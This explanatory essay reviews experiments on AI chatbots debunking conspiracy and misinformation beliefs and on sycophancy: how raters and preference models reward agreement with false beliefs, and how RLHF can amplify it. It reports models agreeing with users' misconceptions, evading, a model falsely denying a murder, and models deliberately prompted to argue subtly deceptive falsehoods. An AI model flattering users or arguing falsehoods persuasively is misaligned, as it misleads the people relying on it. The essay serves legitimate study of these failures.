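In an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with a language model still reduced belief in conspiracy theories when participants thought they were talking to a human (*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*).

*Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, compared AI conversations with something close to a bare denial. The researchers recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Some discussed their claim with an AI that tailored its arguments to that claim, some read a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and others talked to an AI about something else. The tailored conversations reduced people's confidence in their claim more than the statement did. Appealing to participants'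 values as well as giving them information made no significant difference. A conversation takes longer than reading a sentence, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference, but the unrelated conversation shows that talking to an AI wasn't enough by itself.

These results agree with the research on refutation texts and alternative explanations. In the 2024 conversations, the model mostly offered evidence and other explanations of the same events. It could also respond to the evidence each person found most convincing, which a printed correction can't do. However, models told to argue for conspiracy theories can also raise belief in them, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*.

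### When there is little evidence to give

If counterevidence is what changes people's minds, a model should struggle to debunk conspiracy theories about an event that happened last week. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* after two shootings: the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each study began within a week of the shooting, and they included 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, with conspiratorial beliefs about it.

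The models, two versions of Google's Gemini, had finished their training before the shootings, so the researchers gave them a summary of news reports that separated confirmed facts, debunked claims and open questions. Half the participants discussed their theory with the model for at least five rounds. A quarter read a list of 15 sourced facts about the shooting, and the other quarter talked to the model about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

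In the Trump study, the conversation about the theory reduced belief by 7.0 points more than the conversation about pets and 5.6 points more than the list of facts. In the Kirk study, the differences were 7.5 and 6.5 points. Reading the list therefore reduced belief by only about a point more than talking about pets, although the list contained much of the same information as the conversation about the theory. That conversation may have worked better because it answered each person's own reasons, or simply because it held their attention for longer.

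The effect was about half as large as in the 2024 studies, which fits the idea that counterevidence matters, although the models and the theories also differed. Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, and in conversations about that shooting the model relied less on facts and reasoning than it had with older theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, asked questions and recommended credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and there the model argued much as it had about older theories. The researchers didn't randomly assign these approaches, so we don't know how well each one worked.

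The Trump study's result need not conflict with *Just the facts*, in which persuasion failed without counterevidence. The model in the Trump study had facts about the shooting and could point out that nobody had produced evidence of a plot. That lack of evidence is a good reason to be less confident in a theory, even if no one can yet say what really happened.

In the Trump study, 32 people quit the conversation about their theory, while only 3 quit the one about pets, which had half as many people assigned to it. The researchers counted everyone who quit as unchanged, so the dropouts don't inflate the effect. The Kirk study had no such imbalance, but in 34 of its conversations the model incorrectly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered, even though its instructions contained the facts.

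In both studies, the researchers later asked about new events, but they didn't measure whether the original belief had returned. Two months after the first study, another man was charged with trying to assassinate Trump. People who had discussed their earlier theory had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about this would stay hidden. After the Kirk study, the conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a church in Michigan. General conspiracy beliefs were 3.3 points lower, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

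### Correct answers without better judgement

Someone who has given up a false belief with a model's help may not recognise the next false claim. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* by following 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news headlines with images were real or fake. They discussed each one with an AI and judged it again, then judged new items without help. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search, was instructed to persuade people of the right answer.

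Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate after discussing an item. But by the last session, their accuracy on new items they judged alone after the conversations was 15.3 points lower than in the first session. Nearly all of this decline came from becoming worse at spotting fakes, while their recognition of real news stayed about the same.

The study offers no sign that people learned to judge news for themselves, but it's weaker evidence that the AI made them worse, because everybody used the AI and there was no comparison group to show how people would have done on a month of similar tests without it. The researchers suggest that participants may have come to depend on the AI or may just have been tired by that stage of the session. At the start of each session, before any help, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the month, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.3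 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no change at all. Fatigue or short-lived dependence would fit this result.

Some ways of explaining may teach more than others. When the AI asked guiding questions, participants tended to do better on fake items before receiving help, and they tended to do worse when it gave the answer at the start. These are correlations from a small sample, and the AI may have responded differently to people who were already good at the task. But when comparing two responses, a rater who likes quick, correct answers could easily prefer the one that teaches less.

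### A chatbot that corrects and a chatbot that only discusses

All these models had instructions to change people's minds. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) removed that instruction for some participants. They studied ten common misconceptions about investing, such as the belief that better-run companies are always better stocks to buy. A well-run company's shares can be a poor investment if their price is already too high.

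In each of three studies, participants rated the misconceptions from −100 to 100 without knowing they were false. They then explained why they believed the one they had rated highest. In the first study, GPT-4o argued against that misconception, using reasons the researchers had collected from finance professors. Belief in it fell about 30 points more than belief in statements without a correct answer, such as "cats are better pets than dogs." The effect was still detectable 10 days later among participants who returned.

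The second study divided 785 Americans among four conditions, and the researchers analysed 721 of them. The table compares their beliefs with those of a group that had only defined some financial terms.

| What people did after explaining their belief | People analysed | Belief compared with the last group | Share who moved at least 5 points further toward the misconception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
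| Talked to a chatbot with instructions to change their mind | 144 | 49 points lower | 8% |
| Talked to a chatbot with instructions only to discuss the belief | 198 | No clear difference | 28% |
| Wrote out their own reasons for the belief | 191 | No clear difference | 20% |
| Defined financial terms | 188 | – | 11% |

When instructed to correct misconceptions, GPT-4o brought people's average score from about 56 to roughly neutral. Without that instruction, it did no better on average than a vocabulary exercise, and more than twice as many people ended up with a noticeably stronger misconception. This outcome, which Ross and colleagues call entrenchment, was also significantly more common than among people who wrote out their reasons without a chatbot.

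The comparison groups make this better evidence than the early reports of backfire, but it doesn't prove that the conversation strengthened people's beliefs overall. The reported coefficients imply that ratings in the last group fell by about 10 points, as expected from regression to the mean, and that ratings after the neutral discussion fell by nearly as much. A discussion could therefore have made second ratings more variable, with more large rises and more large falls. We can't tell this from entrenchment using only the share of people whose ratings rose.

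The correcting chatbot's effect may also be somewhat overstated. The researchers excluded 41 people in that group for sending fewer than three relevant messages, but didn't apply that rule to the other groups. If those 41 had changed no more than the people who defined financial terms, the effect would have been about 38 points instead of 49, which is still large.

### Why didn't the model correct people anyway?

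GPT-4o could produce effective arguments against these misconceptions, but it didn't use them in the neutral discussion. Ross and colleagues attribute this to the model's own inconsistent stance. They wrote a correct statement for each misconception, then asked GPT-4o five times how much it agreed with each statement. A consistent model would have agreed strongly with the correct statements and disagreed equally strongly with the misconceptions. But GPT-4o agreed on average with several misconceptions, and sometimes switched between agreement and disagreement when asked the same question again.

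A participant might therefore have talked to a model that endorsed the misconception. Ross and colleagues suggest that even if the model didn't endorse it, discussing it seriously without challenging it may imply that it is reasonable. They acknowledge they couldn't test this directly. It would help to know whether entrenchment was more common with the misconceptions that GPT-4o tended to endorse.

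The instructions are a simpler explanation for the lack of correction. The researchers told the model to "maintain neutrality" and to help the person reflect, not to change their mind. Even a model that could identify every misconception as false would have had to leave them uncorrected to follow these instructions. So the neutral condition doesn't show what GPT-4o would have done without them. An inconsistent stance could explain why the model sometimes endorsed an error, but it isn't needed to explain why the model failed to correct one.

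The correcting chatbot had other advantages. Its instructions included the professors' reasons, which the neutral chatbot didn't have, and only its participants had a conversation of several turns. Ross and colleagues conclude that correction requires an explicit intention to persuade. *Just the facts* suggests otherwise, because in that experiment a model that gave people facts without otherwise trying to persuade them also reduced belief. Both results make sense if people mainly need counterevidence. A model provides it when told to persuade or to give the relevant facts, but is less likely to when told to stay neutral.

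In the third study, the researchers varied how advanced the explanation was. Belief fell by about 54 points when the explanation matched people's own estimate of their financial knowledge and by about 26 when it was several levels too simple. People who received the simple version also found the chatbot less convincing and less competent. This is only tentative evidence that raters prefer the explanations that change minds most, because the groups may have differed before the conversation started. Only people who rated themselves as fairly knowledgeable could receive an explanation that was several levels too simple, and in the first study such people had changed their minds less and had been less impressed by the chatbot.

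### Being able to correct and doing it unasked

A model that can debunk a false belief won't necessarily do so unprompted. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the best way to cut up earthworms to double the number in a compost heap. The chatbot may correctly explain why the tails will die if asked whether the worms survive, but still answer the original question by recommending a sharp spade, without correcting the user. An experiment in which researchers tell the model to correct the user would test only its ability to debunk the belief.

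To test how chatbots respond by default, researchers leave out that instruction. FitzGerald, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, and her colleagues asked several chatbots about nine conspiracy theories while posing as a "casually curious" and undecided user. The chatbots, which included versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok from around 2024, differed markedly in how much they pushed back, and the same chatbot could treat one theory differently from another.

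More recent models also differ. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which researchers repeated the same false statement to seven language models throughout a conversation. One model affirmed the statement in 0.08% of its responses and another in 12.3%. Some alternated unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it, though their knowledge of the facts presumably didn't change from one message to the next.

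A developer can change a model's disposition with an instruction, as the experimenters did, or build a system that only corrects, like the models that write fact-checking notes for the social network X. A standing instruction to correct people would be risky for a general chatbot because users are often right. To be useful, its disposition has to depend on whether the user is mistaken. The model that denied Charlie Kirk's murder, for example, was willing to correct people but had the facts wrong.

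Preference training also affects what a model tends to say, because raters judge only the responses it produced, not what it could have explained if asked. In the debunking experiments, researchers decided in advance that the model should argue for the truth, so we can't tell from the results whether raters would have chosen that response.

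## Do raters reward a response that says a belief is wrong?

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues gave crowd-workers a choice that the debunking experiments didn't include, between a response that corrected a user's false belief and one that argued for it. The researchers also scored such responses with the preference model Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2.

### The experiment with 266 misconceptions

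Nearly half of the misconceptions came from TruthfulQA and Maintenance Phase, a podcast about dubious health and diet advice. GPT-4 wrote the rest, and one researcher checked them using web searches and GPT-4. The team sorted the claims into eight difficulty levels by how likely Claude 2 rated each one to be true. "Climate change is a hoax" is on the easiest level, the claim about two earthworms is on level 5, and the claim that there are more natural numbers than even numbers is on level 6. The hardest level includes the claims that the sun looks yellow from space and that Georgia grows the most peaches of any American state.

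The levels are unevenly spaced. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, and each level has roughly 33 claims, so the first six differ almost entirely in probabilities below 1%. Difficulty here also doesn't mean how hard the truth is to explain. Explaining why there are as many even numbers as natural numbers takes some work, while the peach correction needs only the word "California".

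In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers wrote three bare denials, such as "That seems wrong to me", and used the one the preference model scored highest. A language model wrote the explained corrections and the agreeing responses. For the agreeing responses, the researchers told the language model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 responses per misconception, and kept the one that another preference model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the explained corrections.

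For 95% of the misconceptions, the Claude 2 preference model scored a response that agreed with the misconception above one that only denied it. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but for the hardest level of misconceptions, the agreeing response scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure doesn't show that the preference model favoured agreement itself, because the agreeing response was a whole paragraph and the denial was a single sentence. Separating the effect of agreement from that of length would have required a short agreeing response, such as "Yes, that's right." Training a model with these scores would still have tended to favour persuasive falsehoods over bare denials. Adding an explanation made a correction far more competitive, although part of that improvement may also have come from the extra length.

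The crowd-workers compared only the explained corrections with the agreeing responses, so the 95% figure is not direct evidence of people's preferences. Five workers judged each pair, making 1,330 comparisons in total. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably on the harder levels.

### How far the result applies to other raters

The workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. Sharma and colleagues expected outsiders' ratings to be more reliable because outsiders have no belief to defend. A believer might have been harder to persuade. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which talking to sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme, yet the same people rated the chatbots' responses as higher quality.

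The second condition probably made the workers less reliable than raters who can check facts, and it matters more for some claims than for others. Another misconception on the hardest level is that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational. A correction can refute this in one line, because the square root of 2 is irrational and multiplying it by itself gives 2. A worker can check that argument by reasoning, but can't work out which state grows the most peaches that way. If checking matters as much as the research on reasoning suggests, corrections should have won more often on irrational numbers than on peaches. The researchers reported their results by level, which mixes the two kinds of claim.

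The agreeing responses were also unusually persuasive, because the experiment instructed a model to deceive and picked its best attempt out of thousands. Neither normally happens when a chatbot goes along with a user's mistake. The experiment therefore tests how well raters resist skilled arguments for the wrong answer. Raters might choose considerably better between two ordinary responses.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misconceptions on their list may be true. Such errors would be most common on the hardest level, which contains the claims that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. One claim on that level is that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease, which is at least debatable. A rater who preferred the response agreeing with it may have had good reasons, so some of the apparent decline in raters' reliability could come from errors in the list.

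### Picking the best of 4,096 responses

The researchers next used best-of-N to find out what the preference model would select from a large pool. They again told a language model to argue for each misconception and sampled 4,096 responses. Some of these refuted the misconception anyway. Claude 2 judged which ones did, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing a winner:

- The ordinary Claude 2 preference model chose the response with the highest score.
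- The same preference model scored the responses after the researchers had added an opening exchange to the conversation. In it, the user warned that their beliefs might be wrong and asked for a check of the facts, and the assistant agreed.
- An idealised "oracle" chose a refutation whenever the pool contained one.

The ordinary preference model chose refutations more often than random selection did, so its scores favoured the truth to some extent. The version with the added request did somewhat better, and the oracle did much better. On the hardest level, the oracle still chose a response that agreed with the misconception for about 25% of misconceptions, compared with about 75% for the ordinary preference model.

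The oracle fails only when the pool contains no refutation. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the pool contained at least one refutation, but the preference model gave a higher score to a response that agreed with the misconception.

The 75% figure sounds worse than it is, because the agreeing responses had many more chances to be ranked first. If 41 of the 4,096 responses refute the misconception, a preference model whose scores were unrelated to truth would rank one of them first only 1% of the time. The refutations may also have been clumsy, since they came from a model that was meant to write the opposite. The search was through mostly deceptive text, and a developer's chatbot would normally offer a better selection.

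In a separate test, the researchers took up to 32 responses from a model that they had not told to deceive anyone, and used other measures of sycophancy. In one, a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, and the researchers counted how often the response repeated the mistake without giving the right name. Choosing the response that the preference model scored highest made this less common and made the answers depend less on what the user had suggested. However, the responses it chose were still more sycophantic than those it chose when the user had first asked for the truth.

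That request had an effect even though the researchers changed only the conversation and didn't retrain the preference model or collect new ratings. The model must already have learned something about which responses were accurate, but its scores gave accuracy less weight when the user hadn't asked for it. Raters may have taught it this if they usually judged a response by whether it suited what the user seemed to want. A user who says "I think an earthworm cut in half becomes two worms" hasn't clearly asked for a correction.

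### A false answer or no answer

*Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) tested which responses people prefer when they don't have to spot the error themselves. American crowd-workers saw pairs of ChatGPT responses to questions about events too recent for the model to have information on. After reading in the instructions that one response acknowledged this and the other gave false information, they chose the one they preferred.

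In the first version of this experiment, 71 people made five choices each and picked the false response in 69.6% of 355 cases. The second version added a step meant to make people take some responsibility. After choosing, they had to say whether a sentence in their chosen response was true, and anyone who got it wrong had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. This made almost no difference, as another 80 people picked the false response in 68.25% of 400 cases.

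Most of the workers who picked the false response knew it was false. In the second version, those who picked it answered the follow-up question correctly 85% of the time. When asked about their values, the workers rated the importance of ChatGPT providing only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5 on average, and the importance of it providing information even if it is incorrect at 1.25.

Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who say they prefer healthy food and then eat junk. But their workers had to choose between an honest response that was uninformative and a false one that at least looked like an answer, and neither told the reader what had happened. A worker who took "prefer" to mean "which is the better kind of response to the question?" could choose the false one without valuing falsehood. Because the study never offered a response that was both true and informative,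 it can't show that people prefer a falsehood to the truth.

Set beside the 2023 results, the pattern looks like a preference for content.

| True response | False response | Who judged | How often the false response won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare denial | Persuasive paragraph | Claude 2 preference model | 95% |
| Explained correction | Persuasive paragraph | Claude 2 preference model | Usually lost, but won 45% on the hardest level |
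| Explained correction | Persuasive paragraph | Crowd-workers | Tended to lose, but won more often on harder levels |
| Admission of not knowing | Confident false answer | Crowd-workers | 68% to 70% |

The true response did badly when it said little and much better when it explained something. This suggests that raters would prefer an explained correction to a bare denial, and would mark down a chatbot that responded to every misconception with "No comment". The evidence is weaker that they would mark down a friendlier evasion, such as the cheerful remark about soil, because that response offers the reader something.

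The 400 choices came from 80 workers, who made five each. One person's choices probably resemble one another, so the percentages are less precise than they would be if 400 people had each made one choice. The workers also read prepared conversations in which they had no stake. Someone who needed the answer might care more about whether it was right.

### Do raters simply like flattery?

A popular explanation of sycophancy is that raters like agreement, so models trained on their ratings learn to agree. Sharma and colleagues found some support for it in about 15,000 of people's comparisons of responses from Anthropic's models. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, polite or well written they were. The researchers estimated how much each feature affected people's choices when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best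 predictors of which response won. But people also favoured the more truthful response, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

This analysis counted all agreement together, although users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta aimed to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They took up to 50,000 examples from each of three sets of human comparisons and kept a total of 41,783 in which the user had made a claim. A language model judged how well founded each claim was and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

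For each dataset, the researchers took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The table gives this difference in percentage points. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures and leave out pairs in which the two responses didn't differ in the relevant way.

| Dataset | Who chose | Gap | Chose the more agreeable response | Chose the response that wrongly agreed | Chose the response that wrongly pushed back |
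| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers acting as users | +10.6 | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | The users themselves | +8.6 | 59% | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | +1.5 | 52% | 50% | 39% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is warranted, which undermines the simple claim that raters reward flattery. They report that the responses people preferred were only 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points more likely to agree wrongly than the ones they rejected.

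Those differences are small partly because the two responses in a pair usually either both agreed wrongly or both didn't. When only one wrongly agreed, people chose it at least half the time in every dataset. They were much less likely to choose a response that wrongly challenged a user who was right. So even if these raters didn't prefer flattery, their choices gave a model more reason to avoid wrongly correcting someone than to avoid wrongly agreeing. We can't be sure that the agreement or the pushback caused these choices, since a response that misjudges the user's claim may have other faults.

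The pull towards agreement also varied with what the user had said and how open they seemed to criticism.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Invalid claim from a user who seems open to criticism | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |

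The first row is reassuring, because raters should prefer the response that agrees when a user correctly says that the back half of a cut earthworm dies. The datasets differ most in the third row, which covers moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid. People strongly favoured the more agreeable response on Chatbot Arena but slightly favoured the less agreeable one in Community Alignment.

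One possible reason is that on Chatbot Arena the person voting is the person who made the claim. Someone who has just described a quarrel with a friend may dislike being told that the friend had a point. Community Alignment was built to study diverse values, and its participants may have thought more about what a good response should do. But the datasets also contain different claims and responses from different models, so we can't attribute the contrast to who was voting. The last row shows that Chatbot Arena's users slightly preferred the less agreeable response when they were wrong but seemed open to criticism.

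The main comparison leaves out invalid factual claims, which are the closest match to the earthworm example. For American participants in Community Alignment, the researchers report a gap of +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and +3.4 for valid ones. This is the opposite of the reassuring pattern, but it rests on only 375 comparisons.

All of these figures depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as unwarranted agreement. It matched the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 responses. In every case where they differed, the model had labelled the response as unwarranted agreement and the majority hadn't, so some of the agreement that raters chose may have been reasonable. Random errors, by contrast, would make a real preference look weaker than it is. Labels from two other language models showed the same overall direction in all three datasets, but the three models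 often disagreed about individual responses.

### Agreement in manner and agreement in substance

A response can be gentle with a user without accepting what they believe. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined both gentleness and acceptance in responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained more emotional reassurance and more indirect language, such as hedges and suggestions in place of instructions, than the rejected ones. The study found no difference in how often the two groups accepted the user's assumptions.

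Relationship advice differs from a question about worms, and failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none. Still, the result suggests that a correction may gain more from tact than from conceding the point. It also points to a risk that, if raters reward hedging, a model could learn to hedge until the reader can no longer tell that the belief is false.

Even if raters do prefer agreement, that preference may not be the main source of a model's sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after it. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In all three families, the preferred responses still leaned more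 towards sycophancy than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity.

This doesn't entirely rule out the raters' influence. Much of the material from the earlier stage consisted of example answers written by larger models, which had already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues couldn't inspect that training, so the small models may have learned indirectly from raters' choices.

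## When does training on ratings teach a model to explain, to agree or to avoid?

In Yang and colleagues' tests, preference training sometimes made models more sycophantic and sometimes didn't. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically whether such training should make a model more or less sycophantic. The result depends on what raters choose, what the model tends to say before preference training, and how hard the developer then optimises it.

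### How training changes the mix of replies

Before preference training, a model has some probability of giving each reply *y* to a prompt *x*, which Shapira and colleagues write as π_base(y|x). The preference model's score for that reply, its reward, is r(x,y). If training reaches its exact optimum, the trained model's probability of giving the reply is proportional to

π_base(y|x) · e^(β r(x,y)).

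Here β measures how hard the developer optimises for reward. It is 1 divided by the penalty weight in the earlier earthworm calculation, so a penalty weight of 0.1 means a β of 10. At β = 0, training changes nothing. If one reply's reward is a point higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of the first reply's frequency to the second's by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 10.

A reply can therefore become common because it scores well or because the model already gave it often. To find out what happens to agreement, let A be 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

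change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr),

where the covariance and the average both run over the untrained model's replies ("untrained" meaning before preference training). The denominator is always positive. Agreement therefore grows exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward, or in other words when e^(βr) is higher on average among agreeing replies than among the rest.

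When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and only the ordinary average of the rewards matters. Agreement grows if agreeing replies score higher on average than the others, a difference that Shapira and colleagues call the mean reward gap. When β is large, the few best-scoring replies dominate the exponential averages. A few excellent explanations might then decide the outcome under heavy optimisation, even if they hardly raise the average score of the replies that don't agree.

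### From raters' choices to reward gaps

In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. A reply that wins 55% of comparisons leads by ln(55/45), or 0.20 points, while one that wins 95% leads by ln(95/5), or 2.94 points.

If raters' choices fit this formula, the mean reward gap equals the average of these log-odds over pairs in which only one reply agrees. Light training increases agreement when that average is positive.

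Agreeing replies can win most comparisons with corrections and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so silly that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Light training on these choices would make the model agree slightly less.

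Raters may not fit the formula. If they prefer reply A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap still has the expected sign if the raters' tilt is large compared with the preference model's errors. They also construct a four-reply example in which raters' choices tilt towards agreement but the fitted rewards tilt slightly against it.

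### Three replies to one misconception

Suppose a user states a misconception that is hard to dislodge. Before training on ratings, the model agrees 25% of the time, corrects the user with an explanation 5% of the time, and denies the claim without explanation 70% of the time. Raters prefer agreement to denial in 95% of comparisons and explanation to agreement in 55%. The starting rates are invented, but the preferences loosely follow the Claude 2 preference model's scores on the hardest misconceptions. With the reward for denial set at 0, these preferences imply a reward of 2.94 for agreement and 3.14 for explanation.

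At β = 1, training multiplies the weight of agreement by 19, from 0.25 to 4.75, and the weight of explanation by about 23.2, from 0.05 to 1.16. The weight of denial stays at 0.70. Dividing each weight by the total gives 72% agreement, 18% explanation and 11% denial, after rounding. Explanation has the highest score, and its share more than triples, but the trained model agrees with the user about four times as often as it explains.

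| β | Agreement | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (before training) | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 72% | 18% |
| 2 | 77% | 23% |
| 5 | 65% | 35% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 20 | 8% | 92% |

Explanation overtakes agreement at a β of about 8, but agreement stays above its original 25% until β reaches about 13.5. Agreement rises at first because it has a higher average reward than the other replies, which average only 0.21 because bare denials outnumber explanations by 14 to one. Shapira and colleagues use an example with the same structure to prove that rare, high-scoring replies can reverse the direction of training as β grows.

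The example assumes that the preference model ranks explanation and agreement correctly, although they are only 0.2 points apart, so it doesn't establish that developers should optimise harder. If raters preferred explanation 45% of the time instead of 55%, its share at β = 10 would be under 3%, not 60%.

Teaching the model to explain before preference training starts is less risky. If it started out explaining 25% of the time and denying 50%, then training at β = 1 would already make it explain more often than it denies, by 53% to 43%. A model that never explains can't learn to do so from these ratings, because training multiplies the starting probability of explaining, which is zero.

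Shapira and colleagues also point out that training has little effect on a model that almost always gives the same kind of reply, but this is true only of light optimisation. With the rewards above, a model that agreed 1% of the time and otherwise gave bare denials would agree 16% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 3.

Best-of-N differs slightly because it uses only the ranking of the replies, not the size of the gaps between them. In the example, an explanation wins whenever the sample contains one, however narrow its lead. With four samples, explanation wins 19% of the time and agreement 57%. An explanation is more likely than not to win only with 14 or more samples. The result therefore depends on how often the untrained model explains here too.

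### Adding a polite evasion

The theory's measure of agreement has only two values. An explained correction, a bare denial and a pleasant remark about how earthworms help the soil all count as 0. When training reduces agreement, the measure doesn't show whether the model is explaining more or changing the subject more. The penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose as a remedy wouldn't distinguish between the two either.

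We can extend the example to see when evasion would be the most common response after training. Suppose the untrained model evades 40% of the time, denies 30%, agrees 25% and explains 5%, and that evasion has a reward of 2. Raters then prefer evasion to a bare denial 88% of the time, but prefer agreement to evasion 72% of the time. The table compares these raters with others who recognise the error and give agreement a reward of only 1.

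| Raters | β | Agreement | Explanation | Evasion | Denial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Often taken in by the false belief | 0.25 | 33% | 7% | 41% | 19% |
| Often taken in by the false belief | 1 | 52% | 13% | 32% | 3% |
| Often taken in by the false belief | 10 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Recognise the error | 0.25 | 23% | 8% | 47% | 22% |
| Recognise the error | 1 | 13% | 23% | 58% | 6% |
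| Recognise the error | 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Evasion increases most with the better raters. They give agreement lower ratings, and the untrained model explains so rarely that evasion mostly replaces the lost agreement. Evasion remains more common than explanation until β reaches about 1.8, or about 3.8 if the untrained model explains only 0.5% of the time. A developer who finds raters good at spotting errors, but doesn't first teach the model to explain, could therefore end up with an evasive chatbot.

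Heavy optimisation, though, removes replies with middling rewards, as long as the model sometimes gives better ones. At a high β, the model would mostly evade only if evasion earned the highest reward. That might happen with a counterintuitive truth, if raters mistake the explanation for an error but also distrust the reply that agrees with the user.

The reward of 2 is a guess, but some evidence suggests that a preference model might score evasions higher than people would. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to 100 questions, mostly about language technology, so that they made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Three people compared each vague answer with a more specific version. Four public preference models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, and they favoured the vague version more often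 than people did. However, the vague answers still addressed the question, and a reply that ignores the user's mistake may score worse with both people and preference models.

### Does the reward gap predict behaviour?

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions with a user's mistaken guess added. In one, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and guesses that it does. In others, the user doubts the model's previous answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to correct any error. They then scored all 128 with public preference models that other developers had trained on human comparisons.

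The agreeing replies scored higher on average than the corrections for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. The proportion was similar for three preference models, the largest of which was more than 15 times the size of the smallest. The corrections were supposed to give the right answer and justify it, and the test included no deliberate evasions or bare denials.

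The researchers then applied best-of-N to the ordinary replies of another model. As the theory predicts, when N increased, the winning reply agreed with the user more often where the first test had shown a tilt towards agreement, and less often where it had shown a tilt towards correction. A related model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The same preference model sorted the prompts and chose the winning replies, so the best-of-N result mainly shows that a tilt measured on made-to-order replies carries over to natural ones. It can't show that raters' preferences caused the tilt, because Shapira and colleagues didn't examine the raters' choices. They also acknowledge that the two sets of replies may have differed in style. Replies written to support a user probably sound more encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for that or for length. Some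 prompts contain no misconception, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and guesses blue.

### How often do chatbots avoid false claims?

Audits of finished chatbots show how common avoidance is if they count it separately from error. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, runs a regular audit called the *AI False Claims Monitor*. It records whether a chatbot debunks a false claim from the news, repeats it, or gives a "non-response", such as saying that it lacks the context to judge. The June 2025 figures below come from NewsGuard (2025), and those for the two Augusts come from beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which reproduces NewsGuard's results. The August debunking rates are what remains after subtracting the other two rates from 100%.

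| Audit | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Debunked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

News reports concentrated on the first column, which nearly doubled in a year, but debunking also became more common. The chatbots had stopped declining to answer, and a mix of corrections and falsehoods replaced the non-responses. NewsGuard's headline "fail rate" of 40% for June 2025 adds repeated claims and non-responses together, so it does not show when one replaces the other. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also counts repeating a falsehood and failing to challenge it as the same failure.

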